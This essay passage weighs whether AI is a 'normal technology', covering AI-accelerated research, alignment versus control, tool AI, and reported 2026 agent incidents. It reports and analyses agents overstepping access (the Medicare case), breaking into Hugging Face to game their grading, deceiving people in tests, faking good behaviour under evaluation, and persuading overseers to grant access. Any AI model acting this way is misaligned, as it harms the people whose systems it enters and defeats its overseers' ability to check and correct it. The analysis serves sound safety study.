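The best evidence for rapid change comes from the AI company Anthropic, where researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

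The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The company said the information could help other developers move faster.

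Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, progress in algorithms has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

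progress in algorithms ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling this progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

The same formula shows why AI's share of the acceleration is disputed. If computing power for experiments also doubles, doubling the labor is enough to double progress. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its computing power for experiments. Allowing for this expansion reduces AI's share to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Even on Tadepalli's account, AI has made a substantial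 difference.

This strongly supports the AI Futures Project's claim about laboratories, but AI research is unusually easy for AI agents to speed up. A laboratory is both the supplier and the user of its models, so the gap between supplier and user in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model largely disappears. A better model can start helping build its successor without a sale, a contract or an outside regulator's approval. Experiments run on computers, many produce a clear score, and a failed one mostly wastes computing time.

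A hospital usually buys its AI from another company and relies on knowledge that its staff have never written down. It may wait months to learn whether a change in care has helped patients, and it needs the cooperation of doctors, insurers and regulators. A factory has to buy machinery and interrupt production to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Much better AI agents could still speed up deployment by designing a hospital's new procedures in a day and predicting many of the problems. The hospital would then have to try the procedures on patients, at a pace that depends on how quickly patients recover and how much risk it will accept.

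## Does it matter if AI pursues goals of its own?

A hospital can test an AI agent for months before trusting it with patients, but the tests are of little use if the agent behaves well only while someone is checking, or does what the staff asked in a way they would have forbidden. Sytsma's simulations for RAND assumed that developers had solved such problems. How serious these problems are depends on what it means for software to have a goal.

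### Three meanings of "goals of its own"

Imagine that a phone company gives an AI agent the job of resolving complaints. People who worry about the agent's own goals could mean any of these:

- **Unchosen means.** The agent pursues the objective it received, but in a way nobody approved. It closes complaints by granting refunds that the company never authorized.
- **An unintended objective.** Training rewarded the agent for high customer ratings, so it learned to seek approval instead of solving problems. It tells customers that a fault has gone when it hasn't, and it would do the same sort of thing in another job.
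- **Interests.** Things can go well or badly for the agent itself, as they can for a person, so shutting it down might wrong it.

Clearer instructions or tighter permissions can often prevent an AI system from using methods that its users did not choose. An unintended objective is harder to deal with because it remains when the instructions change. A capable system might even behave well in tests so that its developers do not change the objective.

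Neither problem requires consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and an AI system could pursue money or computing power in the same way. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different argument, in which the machine's own interests matter. It regards humanlike machine minds as conscious persons with legal rights, and compares their arrival to sharing the Earth with Neanderthals again. Such minds would not be an ordinary technology even if they were perfectly obedient. But the fear that AI will take control from people doesn't depend on such minds existing.

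### The case for worrying about motives

Byrnes thinks that training in economics makes people overlook motives. Introductory courses teach that two parties do better by trading than by keeping to themselves, with less emphasis on the possibility that one party could kill the other and take its property. People who know the history of colonialism would ask what a powerful newcomer wants, who would win a fight, and whether the newcomer's early friendliness would last. Nobody asks these questions about an injection-molding machine, and Byrnes argues that economists who class AGI as capital stop asking them about AGI too.

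In an invented example, an AI system gains 10 by trading with people. It could instead seize resources worth 40, but it would lose 60 in the conflict, so it trades. If the system becomes so capable that it would lose only 5, seizing the resources yields 35, more than the 10 from trading. The theory of gains from trade is still correct, because trading is still better than isolation, but it doesn't cover the option of taking resources by force.

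People could prevent the theft by giving the system an objective that theft wouldn't serve (alignment) or by keeping theft difficult or risky (control). Many economists would reply that they ignore AI takeovers because they doubt that AI will be able or inclined to take over. If so, the dispute is more about forecasts of AI than about economics courses.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most pessimistic forecast. They expect AI to pass human ability quickly once it comes close, as happened in the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. They think that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction.

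The claim that AI would pursue goals is easier to accept than the claim that those goals would be wrong. A system that can run a company for years has to keep choosing actions that bring some result closer, whatever we call that. But training also instills a lot of the behavior that developers want, so the system's goals may not be wrong.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, helps explain why ordinary testing may not settle this. He distinguishes control over an AI system's motivations from control over its options, and calls situations where it could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can check whether a system follows instructions when disobedience would achieve nothing. They can't safely test whether it behaves well on dangerous inputs, because a system that failed would already be out of control. They therefore have to rely on good behavior carrying over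 from safe situations to dangerous ones.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit an AI system's options. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present the normal technology thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat it. They think people can keep AI a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count AI agents that take many steps alone as tools, provided that people remain in control of them.

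Narayanan and Kapoor consider power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, more important than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology give them vastly more power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they try to stop capable systems from becoming very powerful, whereas alignment researchers try to ensure that a very powerful system won't act against people.

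The methods they list are mostly familiar from engineering and computer security. The phone company could apply "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires, by letting its agent refund at most $50 per customer. Software could alert a manager if refunds suddenly rose, and a circuit breaker could stop them above a daily limit. Auditors could call a sample of customers to check whether their phones worked. These methods don't require anyone to know what the agent is pursuing, so they can catch both unauthorized refunds and false reassurances.

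Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would trust a dangerously literal system with important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it was given such decisions. This is a good argument about methods that people didn't choose for the system, because those tend to show up early. It is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

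Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also separated this argument from their account of slow economic change, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

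The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people more time. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never advanced much further. But it objects that ordinary security is designed for limited opponents. A good password keeps out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also worry about their employees' loyalty, since no security rule can fully protect them from someone inside who works for the other side. The project would rather avoid creating a hostile superintelligence than try to contain one.

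People and software have to enforce the external limits on an AI system, and a sufficiently capable system might deceive the people or break into the software. A bank may require two employees to approve a transfer, but that doesn't help if a system can mislead both of them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will become that capable, and only secondarily about whether control would be enough.

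They also disagree about how to treat the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research could show that the true risk is zero, as measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers had given a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the matter. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also subjective. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, while another quarter put it at 40% or more. It also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. The chance that research could resolve the uncertainty may be a good reason to study a speculative risk, but the risk could still turn out to be large.

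Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their normal technology thesis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. This exclusion limits the thesis's reach. The owners of a military system may give it weapons and broad permissions precisely because they want it to have power.

### Can AI remain a tool?

A simpler way to avoid misaligned agents would be to build only systems that give advice. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such systems. A person has to read the advice and act on it, which is expensive and, in fields such as high-speed trading, too slow. Agents can also learn better by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

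Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the first point. They write that a person who has to approve every action either starts approving them without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe alternative, so they prefer monitoring and limited permissions.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues for tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. In his view, it could provide almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. He thinks governments would restrict uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, because a country that won the race to build it would lose control along with everyone else.

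Tegmark's tools include self-driving cars, which act without asking permission, so he and Gwern disagree less than their terms suggest. Gwern's argument shows why a system that only advises would struggle to compete, but it doesn't show that a car that can only drive must lose to an AI agent that can also found companies. General agents would still have a commercial advantage if one system could replace dozens of specialized ones, and Tegmark's proposal relies on governments to resist the resulting commercial pressure.

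Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to help. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did best. Cruise took more risks and lost its license, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Unreliable agents are also less useful. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To reach 90%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

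Companies lose business over a harm only if somebody notices it and can trace it to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a case where market pressure failed. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and competition pushed companies to rely on them more. A company will lose customers if its AI agent crashes a car, but may not if the agent quietly damages a stranger's computer system.

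### AI agents that misbehaved in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases of its AI agents misbehaving, including four in October that involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four as "critical" but did not discover them until months later.

One earlier case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In June, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs reached parts of a government statistics service that the government says were not public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares OpenAI's account with the government's. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the model also wrote files to an internal server, though investigators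 had not confirmed this by late September. Both say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records. Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026).

In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also covers a Claude agent from Anthropic that used deception on people during security tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

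The Medicare case looks like one of unchosen means, because the model was working on the question it had received when it went somewhere it shouldn't have. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because the agents may have been cheating to complete the assigned task, or training may have taught them to seek high scores whatever the task. To find out which, researchers would need to test whether similar agents seek high scores even when their instructions clearly forbid it. Neither case is evidence that the agents have interests.

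Several writers object to calling the agents "rogue", and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the motives suggested by the agents' written reasoning. He thinks the language model was probably rationalizing its outputs afterward with clichés from its training data. That is a good reason not to treat the text as a reliable account of the agents' motives. But the break-in happened whether or not the text was accurate, and the agents' actions are better evidence of their goals than their written reasoning is.

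In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. A truly general intelligence would recognize when a literal reading of its instructions had become absurd, and would question them. In their view, language models can't do this, so the incidents show the limits of their generality. This may describe current models well, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous system. A person can understand what a law is for and still break it, and an AI system could likewise understand what its developers meant and still pursue something else.

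Kapoor and Narayanan describe a wider split between two professions. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security specialists, because known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

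They also now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that needs new research as well as better use of existing methods, a much less confident view than the one in their 2025 guide. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

The first of these admissions affects the whole thesis. If risks came mainly from deployment, slow adoption would give society time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan had already acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that escapes from a test. Hugging Face suffered a break-in even though it hadn't adopted OpenAI's agents, so the limits on the speed of diffusion did not protect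 it.

Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This timing suggests that warnings can come before disasters. But OpenAI took months to find some of the cases it considered critical, and the published cases leave out any that nobody has found.

Others want to restrict the agents themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares them to cars with defective brakes and argues, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), that companies should withdraw the agents until they can fix them. A recall would keep AI closer to a tool by force of law, which is roughly what Tegmark's proposal requires. But it would not cover agents in internal tests, such as the Hugging Face agents.

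### Could AI persuade its overseers?

Human oversight also fails if AI can talk people into giving up control. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They said that control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion were unfounded. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for AI's persuasive ability to stop at the human level. It argued that someone who had known only one village could not have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan.

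The prediction is hard to test because most people lose little by being persuaded in an experiment. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured how well language models persuade people. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking with the AI, so they had nothing to lose. In others, they faced a small loss, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

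Narayanan and Kapoor consider even the charity test weak evidence, because people often donate willingly and may feel the gift was worthwhile. A stricter test would measure whether AI could persuade people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing their savings to a stranger. It would also have to compare the AI with trained human persuaders, since the prediction is about which is more persuasive.

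Even if the prediction holds, it offers limited protection. An overseer who grants an AI agent more access usually sacrifices nothing, and may save time or please an employer, so the agent would only need to convince the overseer that the request was safe.
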